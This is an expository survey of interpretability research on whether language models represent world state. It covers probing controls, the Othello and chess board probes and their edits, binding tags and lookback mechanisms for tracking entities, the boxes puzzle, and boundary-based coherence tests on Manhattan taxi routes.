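Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to name the part of speech of each word in English sentences from the activations of a language model called ELMo. Then they replaced the correct labels with random ones, giving each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels and keeping it the same in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised which word goes with which label.

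A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. It did about as well as the linear probe on the real labels, but it could have learned nearly any labelling of the words. When its hidden layer was cut to 10 units, it still scored 97.2% on the real labels, and its selectivity rose to 16.6 points.

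Selectivity is reassuring when high but ambiguous when low. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, even though other tests had suggested it was unusually selective. The paper questions the assumption that random labels must be absent from the activations. The activations identify the word, which is all a probe needs to look up a label.

A control also has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes activations from different points in a model's written reasoning. A probe could do well just by detecting how far along the reasoning is, so one control gives all activations from the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position.

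Many researchers use only linear probes because these have less capacity to compute the information themselves. But linear probes miss information stored in a more complicated form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a linear probe's failure doesn't show that the information is absent.

### Testing whether the input gave the answer away

A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on its input. If a probe does well on an untrained network, its success on a trained one is weak evidence of learning. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports this comparison for 164 distinctions that a language model might draw. Linear probes had a median accuracy of 65.3% on the untrained network and 99.8% at the first trained checkpoint.

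Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares probes with the input itself. Garg first trains a predictor on a deliberately shallow description of the input, such as which groups of letters appear in a place name. Its score is the floor. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from the full input, and the probe's result becomes

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A result of 0 means the probe does no better than the shallow description, and a result of 1 means it recovers everything there is to recover.

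Garg compared probes from several well-known studies with shallow predictors. Probes that read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations had scored 94% to 98%, but a predictor that saw only the words of the conversations scored 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so they couldn't show whether the chatbot represents its users. Probes for truth, trained on statements that compare numbers, scored 97% on statements about Spanish translations, where the shallow predictor was at chance.

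The locations of places in Llama-2 were an intermediate case. Letter groups alone accounted for 61% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world, and the probes recovered 63% to 77% of the remaining variation. Within New York City, the probes did not clearly outperform the letter groups, which include the names of boroughs. The worldwide result doesn't rule out that word co-occurrence alone produced the map, because the letter groups capture spelling, not co-occurrence.

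### The beakers study and its easy cases

The beakers experiment shows why even several controls may not be enough. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) gave two language models, BART and T5, a description of seven beakers followed by instructions to pour, drain or mix. Both models can use later text when computing activations for earlier words. The researchers applied a linear probe to the activations at the words that first described each beaker, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", to see whether those activations now reflected the beaker's final contents.

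| What produced the prediction | Single beakers right | All seven right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 7.6% |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% |
| Repeating the opening description | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| Always giving the most frequent final state | 32.4% | 0.0% |

The probe results don't establish the researchers' conclusion that the models encode the final state of each beaker, although the comparison with an untrained network seemed to support it. The probe was applied to the words that state the opening contents, and nearly all its successes were cases in which a beaker ended up unchanged or empty. Kim and Schuster later separated out these easy cases, and by their figures only about one success in 200 required following the changes. The 14.3% doesn't establish the conclusion either, because a model could get all seven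 beakers right by noticing which one was drained.

Kim and Schuster left open whether the models were unable to track the beakers or the experiment was unsuited to showing that they could. Scoring the hard cases separately, as they did, is useful in other studies too, because it can reveal failures that an average hides. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found a similar gap with probes that judge whether a piece of reasoning is valid. The probes were accurate on new cases of the kind they had been trained on, but fell to chance or below on cases the model had judged wrongly. This is the expected result if the probes were detecting the model's own judgment rather than whether the reasoning was valid.

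### Changing the activations

None of these controls shows whether the network uses the information. For that, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output.

One way is to erase a direction. If u is a list of numbers of length 1 that points in the direction a probe has found, researchers replace the activations h with

h′ = h − (h · u)u

If h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), so whatever the network stored along the first axis is gone. If the model then gets worse at questions about empty boxes but not at other questions, it was probably using that direction. But erasure can be incomplete. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) used a similar linear method to remove information about chemical composition from networks that model atoms. Linear probes could then recover nothing about average atomic mass, but a more flexible probe still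 accounted for 68% to 95% of its variation.

Another way is to swap activations between two inputs, as Li, Nye and Andreas did with the beakers. They wrote two texts with the same opening, one ending by draining the first beaker and the other by draining the second. They then replaced the first text's activations for the second beaker's description with the corresponding activations from the second text. If those activations carry the state and the model uses them, it should continue as if both beakers were empty, although each text drains only one. With T5, 75.4% of the instructions generated after the swap made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original sets of activations.

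A successful swap shows that the changed activations affect the output in the way the researchers' interpretation predicts. A probe score can't show this. But the swap tests only the information it moves, which in this experiment was whether a beaker had been drained, one of the easy cases. The result is good evidence that the models used a record of which beakers were empty, but it doesn't show that they could work out what was in a beaker after several pours.

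A failed intervention is harder to interpret. The network may have a second copy of the information elsewhere, or the probe may have found a direction that merely correlates with the one the network uses. Later layers can also undo an edit, because they draw on activations that still reflect the original input. So a failure shows only that one particular edit had no effect, not that the network doesn't use the information.

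### The board inside an Othello network

The best-known use of these methods is on the network that learned Othello from lists of moves. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Working out which moves are legal therefore requires knowing the colour of every disc, which depends on all the moves since it was placed.

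In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves, then probed it for whether each square was black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network and about 26% on the untrained one. The researchers concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly, although a sceptic could object that the more powerful probe had computed the board state itself.

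Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used a linear probe to classify each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by colour. The probe was correct for up to 99.6% of squares. The network predicts moves for both sides, so "mine" and "yours" are the useful categories. Earlier linear probes for colour failed because a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a weight that correctly turns "mine" into "black" on odd moves gives the wrong colour on even ones.

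Garg's comparison of probes with a simple baseline supports this account. The baseline predictor knows who placed each disc but ignores all later colour changes, and it gets 80% of squares right. The linear probe for black and white scored only 74%, so its result was no evidence that the network keeps track of the changes. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" recovered 92% of what the baseline missed.

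Li, Hopkins and colleagues then edited the network's representation of the board. They chose one square, adjusted the activations until the probe classified the disc there as a different colour, and had the network predict the next move. Editing a single layer was unlikely to work. In an example they examined, the next layer restored the disc's original colour, so they repeated the edit at five successive layers.

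To score the result, they listed the legal moves on the altered board and compared them with the same number of the network's top predictions. Each wrong prediction counts as two errors, one for the illegal move and one for the legal move it displaced. Over 1,000 boards, the average was 0.12 errors, or about one wrong prediction in every 17 boards. Without the edit, the network's predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors on the altered boards.

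The researchers also tried 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. Writing these boards into the network's activations reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the study's strongest result, because the positions can't have appeared in training, so the network can't have been recalling what usually follows them. It seems to have computed the legal moves from the edited board.

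Nanda and colleagues got equally good results with a simpler edit. They took the direction their probe had learned for "mine", "yours" or "empty" and added a multiple of it to the activations at each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors on average, and removing a disc left 0.02. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) splits such directions into one part for the square and another for what is on it.

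### Rules of thumb in the same network

If the network always worked out the board before choosing a move, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues checked each layer and found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the network sometimes got all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the whole board. This became more common as the game went on. Late in a game, few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move, so a cruder rule may be enough to find the legal moves. But edits to the network's representation of the board still worked on 1,000 late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors. The network apparently uses both the board and some shortcuts.

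Other researchers have put more weight on the shortcuts. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) cite a 2024 post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, as showing that the network's world model is fragmented. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who worked on the original study, accept that the network relies on brittle heuristics even though it represents the board internally.

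People on both sides use "heuristic" for two different things. One is a rule that bypasses the board state, such as a late-game rule that picks moves without using the whole board. The other is a narrow rule for updating the board, which covers one line of squares and one pattern of discs. A network could use hundreds of these narrow rules to represent the board without ever learning the general rule for changing colours, though it would go wrong wherever a rule was missing. Probes and edits can show that the network represents the board and that this representation affects its moves, but not how the network computes it.

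Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the Othello result to other models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that the models learned very similar features of the board. They consider this much stronger evidence for an inner board than the earlier studies provided. The similarity makes it unlikely that the inner board is peculiar to one network, but it is not evidence that the models use those features to choose moves. The best evidence for that is still the edits.

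### Chess and the open dispute

Linear probes can also read the positions of the pieces from the activations of chess networks trained on lists of moves. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) cites this finding as a sign that strong chess models do more than memorise move statistics. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) describes later work in which editing these features predictably changed the probabilities of moves.

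Balogh and Jelasity reached a much more sceptical conclusion after training 24 chess networks on six collections of games. The best network made legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary test games. The researchers then built opponents that played legal moves chosen to provoke illegal replies, and every network eventually made some. One opponent picked the moves that most confused the board probe. If the networks relied on the board that the probe reads, this should have worked well, but it sometimes worked less well than letting the network choose its opponent's moves.

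In the networks with the most training data, only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves that this opponent provoked would have been legal on the board that the probe decoded. So in most cases, the network made an illegal move even though its activations contained the information needed to rule it out.

In a further test, Balogh and Jelasity calculated the direction in which the final activations would have to change to improve the probe's answer, and the direction that would improve the next move. The two directions were almost at right angles in all 24 networks. Training a network to report the board as well as predict moves made little difference to how easily an opponent could provoke an illegal move. They conclude that in most of the networks, the board that the probe reads plays no causal role in choosing moves.

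That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Their probes read only the last layer, where a network has nearly finished computing its move and may no longer use the board. In the Othello network, the successful edits began in the middle layers. A network could use the board there and still carry an unused copy to the last layer, which would produce the same right angles. The illegal moves are harder to reconcile with a network that uses the board, but a network that uses it most of the time and a shortcut the rest of the time could also make them.

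The evidence that an inner board guides moves is therefore stronger for the Othello network, because the edits tested this directly. The question is still open for these 24 chess networks, and the obvious way to settle it is to edit their inner boards at several layers and check whether their moves change to match.

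## Keeping properties attached to the right object as things change

The Othello network always plays on the same board, so training can reserve part of its activations for each of the 64 squares. Training can't do this for the boxes puzzle, because any of 100 nouns may appear in any box. The link between the apple and Box 0 exists only in the text, so a language model has to form that link in its activations as it processes the text, and account for the change when the apple moves.

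### Tags that an entity and its property share

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied binding in texts where nothing changes. In a typical text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the question is which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model adds a tag to the activations of each person and each country, and that a person and country that belong together get matching tags. For the k-th pair in the text, the activations are

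entity: f_E(e) + b_E(k)

property: f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f_E(e) is a list of numbers that stands for the entity e, such as Bob, and b_E(k) is a tag, also a list of numbers, that marks the k-th pair, whoever is in it. The second line does the same for the property a, such as Thailand. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

To test this, they took the average difference between the activations of the second country and those of the first over 500 texts. The particular countries cancel out, which leaves the difference between the two tags. Adding it to the first country and subtracting it from the second should swap the tags, so that the model answers "Bangkok" for Alice. They did this with a LLaMA model of 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network):

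| Edit | Right about the first person | Right about the second person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both restored the right answers because the tags matched again. Random edits of the same size had almost no effect, so the wrong answers didn't come from general damage to the activations.

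The model assigns the tags in order of appearance, but position matters little afterwards. When Feng and Steinhardt changed the position information so that the two people had in effect traded places, the answers hardly changed.

Tags from one task also work in another. With three pairs, where guessing gives 33%, the model scored 88% with the task's own tags, 71% with tags from questions about coloured shapes, and 47% with tags from short biographies. The edits worked better in larger models, which suggests that these models use the tags more consistently. But the mechanism isn't universal, since Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model binds the property to the entity directly.

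### Looking back for the answer

Matching tags show which things belong together, but the model still has to retrieve the right word. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama-3-70B-Instruct does this in stories about two characters. For example, Bob fills one container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and the model has to say what Carla believes hers contains.

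They call the mechanism a lookback, and it has three parts. The payload is the information to fetch, the address is a label stored beside it, and the pointer is a matching label at the place where the model needs the information. Attention compares the pointer with the addresses in the earlier text and brings back the payload where they match. The model does this twice:

1. While processing the story, it copies tags for the character and the container to the token for the drink. The tags record the order of mention, so "coffee" ends up with tags for the second character and the second container.
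2. The question mentions Carla and her container, so copies of their tags reach the last token. They match the tags at "coffee", and the model fetches a further tag that means "the second drink".
3. About twenty layers later, the model uses that tag to look back again and fetches the word "coffee".

The best evidence for the intermediate tag is a wrong answer that would be hard to explain without it. Prakash and colleagues wrote another story with new drinks and the characters in the opposite order, so that the right answer was "tea", the first drink. They then copied the activations at its last token into the original story. If those activations held the answer itself, the model should output "tea". If they held only "the first drink", it should output "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Copying any layer from 34 to 52 produced "beer", and copying layers after 56 produced "tea". So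 for many layers the activations hold the answer's position but not yet the answer itself.

These experiments used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so they don't explain how it fails. Prakash and colleagues suggest that training would favour such a mechanism because a model processes a story before it reaches the question. It can't work out the answer to every question that might follow, and labelling the facts and fetching them later takes less computation.

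### Why order is not enough in longer texts

Tags based on order work well with two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested texts with up to twenty pairs and found that models combine three ways of pointing to an answer.

They separated the three with pairs of texts. In the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activations at the last token of the second text into the first, just before the model would fetch its answer. The new answer depends on what those activations point to:

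| Mechanism | What the copied activations point to | Answer in the first text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | the word "pie" | pie |

The reflexive mechanism is useful because attention only reaches backwards. If the question is who loves tea, the answer is "Tim", which comes before "tea" in the text. The activations at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, so the model needs another way to point to him.

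With twenty pairs, the positional mechanism controlled answers about the first and last pairs. For pairs in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and its influence spread to neighbouring pairs. A formula that combines all three mechanisms predicted the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every candidate the same probability. The researchers fitted the combined formula to small models, but found the same mixture of mechanisms in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

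When they put 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the pairs, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became very imprecise in the first half of the text. This may help explain why language models often miss facts in the middle of long documents. An imprecise positional mechanism should also cause errors in the boxes puzzle where the model names something from a neighbouring box. Tang and colleagues saw CodeLlama-13B make errors like this.

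### One puzzle from start to finish

Tang and colleagues studied what happens to these mechanisms when the text describes changes. Much of their work concerns attention heads, which are units within a layer that each look for a particular kind of information in the earlier text. In CodeLlama-13B, they found groups of heads that pass information along a chain. The question "Box 1 contains the" would go through roughly these steps:

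1. At "the peach is in Box 1", heads in early layers store the peach's order tag at the box number.
2. At "Put the watch into Box 1", mostly different heads do the same for the watch.
3. At "Remove the jar from Box 2", the token "jar" gets a mark that means "removed".
4. At "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", the token "apple" gets a removal mark too, while the number of its new box gets a mark that it is there.
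5. At "Box 1" in the question, heads look back at earlier mentions of Box 1 and collect the order tags stored there.
6. At the final "the", other heads use those tags to find the objects and make them more likely answers. The removal marks make the jar and the apple less likely.

One mark makes the model more likely to name the apple, and the other makes it less likely. Whether the model names it presumably depends on which effect is stronger. This sequence combines results from experiments on single operations, and nobody has traced the whole puzzle in a single experiment.

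The chain also explains only the first object in the answer. After naming one object, the model has to repeat the search without naming the same object again, and CodeLlama-13B is bad at this. On puzzles with a single "put" operation, the first object it named was right 91% of the time, but the complete answer only 19%. It tended to name either the original contents or the added object, rarely both.

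### Gathering facts instead of updating a record

A model could keep a record of all seven boxes and update it after every operation, as SHRDLU did with its table of blocks. To look for such a record, Tang and colleagues trained two sets of linear probes on the activations at the final "the". They trained one set to predict the location of each of the 100 possible objects, which could be any of the seven boxes or "not present". They trained the other to predict whether each object was in the box that the question was about.

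Most of the 100 objects never appear in a given puzzle. On the objects that do appear, the probes for every location scored below 0.3 in all layers of CodeLlama-13B, while those for the queried box reached nearly 0.9. These scores aren't directly comparable, because guessing gives about 0.12 on the first task and 0.5 on the second. The queried-box probes also found only 63% of the objects in that box, and only 57% of the objects they placed there belonged there. Even so, if the model had an accurate record of all seven boxes at that token, the probes for every location should have scored much higher than 0.3.

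The model might have kept a record of the boxes' contents earlier in the text and dropped it once the question made most of it irrelevant. To check this, Tang and colleagues also probed the box number in each operation for what that box contained at that moment. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes found only 29% of the objects, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were really there. In Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 51% and 15%. However, Tang and colleagues trained these probes only on the last layer, so the probes could have missed a record in the middle layers.

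They also checked whether the model applies the operations one at a time in successive layers. If it did, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents. Instead, both appeared in about the same layers, which suggests that the model combines the operations in parallel.

Intervention experiments support the same conclusion. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used a puzzle in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The next sentence swaps the contents of R and S, and a question about what is in R follows. If the model rewrote its record at the swap, the full stop after the swap sentence would be a natural place to find the new contents of every box. Copying in activations from a different puzzle at that full stop affected only the answer about the box in the original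 question. Copying in activations just before the answer had a larger effect, whichever box the question was about.

That larger effect is weak evidence, since the activations just before an answer should affect it on any theory. The route that the word "sock" takes is more informative. It goes straight from its original mention to the answer, without passing through the label of its new box. The model seems to leave the original facts as they are and redirect its search from R to S when it reaches the question.

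A small part of the network is enough for this. In a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, 38 of the 672 attention heads gave 89% accuracy on their own, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for 38 heads chosen at random. Oh and Demberg found similar circuits in another Gemma model and two Llama models, although the Llama models rely more on labels stored in the earlier text. Their main experiments used a single swap, so the circuit may not be enough for longer sequences.

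Models also seem to fetch facts on demand when a text describes more than one version of a thing. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, used texts in which a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. They found that models use much the same kind of tag to select the right version for paintings, beliefs, dreams and the past. The models looked up the colour in the earlier text when it was needed rather than carrying it forward.

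Transformers, the type of network behind these models, can learn to combine a series of changes correctly. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained models to predict where objects end up after a series of rearrangements. Some learned to merge neighbouring rearrangements until only one remained. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out some outcomes. Tang and colleagues suspect that the boxes puzzle doesn't encourage models to combine changes because its operations name the objects, so looking up the names usually works.

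### A removal mark that ignores the box

When CodeLlama-13B processes "Remove the jar from Box 2", information about the removal appears at both "jar" and "2". Tang and colleagues erased this information at one token at a time to find out which the model uses. The jar reappeared in the answer only when they erased it at "jar". The model therefore relies on a mark that records which object was removed but not which box it came from.

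The information at the box number would be more useful because it specifies the box, but it becomes less accurate as the text gets longer. The mark on the object is cruder but stays fairly stable, which may be why the model relies on it. A removal suppresses an object more strongly when it involves the queried box, which suggests some box-specific effect, but that effect is too weak to prevent the errors. Code training doesn't seem to cause the general suppression, because Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B show it too.

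The finding predicted errors that the original puzzles could never reveal, so the researchers wrote 300 puzzles of each of three new types. A failure means that the model wrongly leaves out an object that the text says was removed. In those cases, the researchers erased the removal mark at a single layer and checked whether the object came back:

| New puzzle | Failures, 13B | Failures, 70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
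| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text removes "the hat" from Box 0 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The puzzles with two pills are the fairest test. An instruction to remove a hat from a box without one is odd, and a person might reasonably assume the writer meant Box 3. The prediction failed for the larger model when an object was removed and then put back, so that model must have some way for a later operation to override the mark. The larger model's 50% repair rate in that row comes from only about three failures.

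Erasing the mark often brings the missing object back, which supports the explanation. These repairs aren't a practical fix, because the researchers picked the best layer and already knew which mark to erase. They also can't teach a model the order of events, which is probably why they worked less well for the 13B model when the peach returned.

Scores on the ordinary puzzles depend heavily on the prompt. Given only the puzzle, Llama-3.1-70B named the exact contents of a box after one operation on it 28.8% of the time. With two worked examples added, it scored 91.3% after one operation and 57.3% after seven.

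### How people and models follow a story

Results from more natural texts look much better. Drożdż and Heilbron gave their stories about tidying a room to 48 native English speakers, who had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. The stories had four levels of complexity, from one object in one place to three objects moving among three places. Accuracy fell from 87.2% to 65.0% when people had to recall the location themselves, and from 89.0% to 76.0% when they chose between two answers. People did no better on objects that the story had mentioned more recently, so the number of things to follow seems to matter more than the length of the text. (The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a task, which makes the human results look slightly better.)

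The test for models compared two continuations, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. In the Pythia family, accuracy rose from 53.5% for the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, to 89.6% for the largest, with 12 billion. The model with 410 million parameters already matched the human average. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were almost perfect at every level, including a fifth level, with four objects, that people didn't attempt.

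A model might do well by relying on the fact that keys often end up in boxes. To check this, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the ordinary objects with invented words such as "pothlard", and with unlikely things such as a volcano or happiness. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original results.

The models therefore did better than people who read under time pressure and without notes. This advantage is real but unsurprising, since a model has access to every earlier word of the story when it answers.

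The two studies can both be right because they test models on different questions. In the stories, the model has to say where an object is, which is usually wherever somebody last put it. In all the example stories that Drożdż and Heilbron published, the right answer is the last place named in the last sentence that mentions the object. A model can find it with a lookback to one sentence. In the boxes puzzle, the model has to say what a container holds, so it has to collect several objects from different sentences and leave out those that have gone. The stories also never include two objects with the same name. A model with CodeLlama's faulty removal mark could do well on every story and still get the two pills wrong.

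Invented words prevent guesses based on what objects are like, but a model could still answer by finding the last place mentioned. A harder test would be a story in which Sophia puts the key in a box and then empties the box into a bag. The last sentence doesn't mention the key, so a model would have to track what was in the box.

Both studies used open models released between 2023 and early 2025, which are well behind the best models of 2026, so we can't infer from their failure rates how often current models make these mistakes. Current models may still use binding tags and lookbacks even if their error rates differ, since both mechanisms appear in several model families and sizes, but no one has confirmed this in the strongest current models.

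### Whether gathering facts on demand counts as representing the state

There is a good case that a model represents the state of the boxes even if it holds labelled facts about them and works out what is in Box 1 only when somebody asks. A bank could store only deposits and withdrawals and calculate a balance when a customer asks, and we wouldn't say that it had lost track of the money. SHRDLU also calculated some relations between blocks only when they were needed.

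People may work in a similar way. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) tested people on planning routes through a grid and predicting how objects would move. The results suggest that people add to their picture of a scene as they think it through, rather than completing it beforehand. People, too, would often fail a test that counted only a complete record made in advance as representing a situation.

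The argument against saying that the model tracks the boxes is that the printed puzzle also contains everything needed to work out the answer, and nobody thinks the page tracks them. Labelling each object with its box is a start, but the difficult part is applying the changes, which the model doesn't seem to have done before the question arrives. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model supports this objection because it requires a simple map, and a map that had to carry out all the moves itself wouldn't be simple.

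The comparison with a bank also assumes that the bank calculates balances correctly. CodeLlama's removal mark has much the same fault as a bank that cancels every customer's £50 deposit whenever one customer withdraws £50. Such a bank would not be keeping track of balances, even if its list of transactions were complete.

If the text says to move the contents of Box 0 to Box 1 and then the contents of Box 1 to Box 2, a model that keeps a running record can look up what each box holds at that point, but a model that works out the contents only when the question arrives has to trace back through the whole chain within a fixed number of layers.

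The evidence best supports the claim that, once the question names a box, the models in these studies represent much of what is in that box and use that information to answer. Nobody has found a representation of all seven boxes in these models.

### What writing out the steps changes

Within a single token, information in a transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result from a late layer can't return to an early one for further processing. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that writing the result down returns it to the early layers, because the model processes its own words as new input. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the input text as the only memory a transformer can write to while it answers.

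A model that writes "Box 1 now contains the peach, the watch and the apple" after the last move only has to find the latest line about Box 1, instead of combining operations from across the text. Tang and colleagues add that written steps shorten the stretch of text over which the marks at the box numbers have to last.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) distinguishes two ways written steps can help a model. They give it more computation before it answers, and they can store results for later use. To test whether an answer depends on the steps, researchers cut them short, insert mistakes or replace them with filler. If, after such an edit, the model writes that the apple is in Box 4 but answers that it is in Box 1, it didn't get its answer from the written steps.

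*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) notes that writing out the state after each change takes more tokens as the number of changes grows. A full list of seven boxes after each of twelve operations would take 84 entries. The paper's alternative is a network that carries a state forward as it processes the text, so that its context doesn't grow with the number of changes.

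## Whether a system treats the same situation as the same

Different texts can leave the same contents in each box. In one text, the apple moves from Box 0 straight to Box 1, and in another it goes to Box 4 first. A system that keeps track of the boxes should give the same answer to every later question after either text, and it should answer some questions differently if the apple stays in Box 4. A system that does both is coherent. (Herrmann and Levinstein use the word for marks of truth that fit together logically.) Researchers can test coherence from a system's answers, without reading its activations.

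### Telling states apart by what can follow

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into two tests. They apply to any world that works like a finite automaton, which has a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. For example, a lift in a five-storey building starts on floor 1 and has two commands, "up" and "down". The states are the five floors, and the only illegal commands are "down" on floor 1 and "up" on floor 5.

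Floors 2 and 3 allow the same next commands, so a tester who checks only the next command can't tell them apart. But "down, down" is legal from floor 3 and illegal from floor 2. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that if an automaton has no redundant states, then for any two different states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other.

The boundary between two states is the set of continuations that are legal from the first but become illegal from the second only at their last step. For floors 3 and 2, it includes "down, down" and "up, down, down, down". Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted by a language model if the model gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, usually 1%. The model's boundary between any two texts is then the set of continuations that it accepts after the first text but rejects after the second only at the last token.

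Two scores compare the true boundary with the model's:

boundary recall = share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first text and rejects after the second

boundary precision = share of the model's boundary that is really legal from the first state and illegal from the second

The compression test uses two texts that lead to the same state, such as "up" and "up, up, down". The true boundary is empty, so recall is undefined and the model is wrong to distinguish between the texts at all. A pair scores 1 if the model treats both texts the same and 0 otherwise. In practice, the researchers sample 30 continuations that the model accepts after the first text, and the pair fails if the model rejects any of them after the second.

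The distinction test uses two texts that lead to different states, and it reports both precision and recall.

### Legal moves from a predictor that knows nothing

A simple game shows why checking the next move isn't enough. In cumulative Connect-4, two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone has already made a line of four. The state is the number of disks in each column, and the only illegal move is to drop a disk into a full column.

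A predictor could ignore the game and give each column a probability of one in seven. If a column can hold 1,000 disks, it has 1,001 possible heights, and only one of them is full. No column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of states, and in those states any move the predictor predicts is legal.

A system that accepts any continuation after any text never tells two boards apart, so its recall on the distinction test is zero. It would pass the compression test perfectly for the same reason. A tester needs both tests, because a system can pass the compression test by treating all boards as the same and half of the distinction test by treating them all as different.

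Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that gets the next moves exactly right after every possible text also gets every longer continuation right. But a model can be nearly right about the next move without being nearly right about the state. They give an example of two boards that allow the same next moves, where the allowed moves differ only after at least four more moves. Some of the continuations that distinguish the two boards are 30 moves long.

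### Taxi rides in Manhattan

In the main study, the researchers tested whether a network can learn a street map from directions alone. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training text contained an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "N, NW, E". They trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes on maps with distances randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

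All three gave good directions. For new pairs of origin and destination, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Older kinds of test also gave high scores, but the new ones did not:

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds location | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
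| None (random weights) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random walks could tell different places apart, but half the time it treated two routes to the same place differently. The differences appeared beyond the first turn after each route, so the network scored 100% on compression when the researchers compared only that turn.

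These scores depend on the threshold. If a turn needs a probability of 10% to count as accepted, the random-walk network's compression score falls to 0.16. If one in a million is enough, the score rises to 0.99, but recall on the distinction test drops to 0.11 because the network accepts almost any turn. No threshold the researchers tried gave high scores on every measure.

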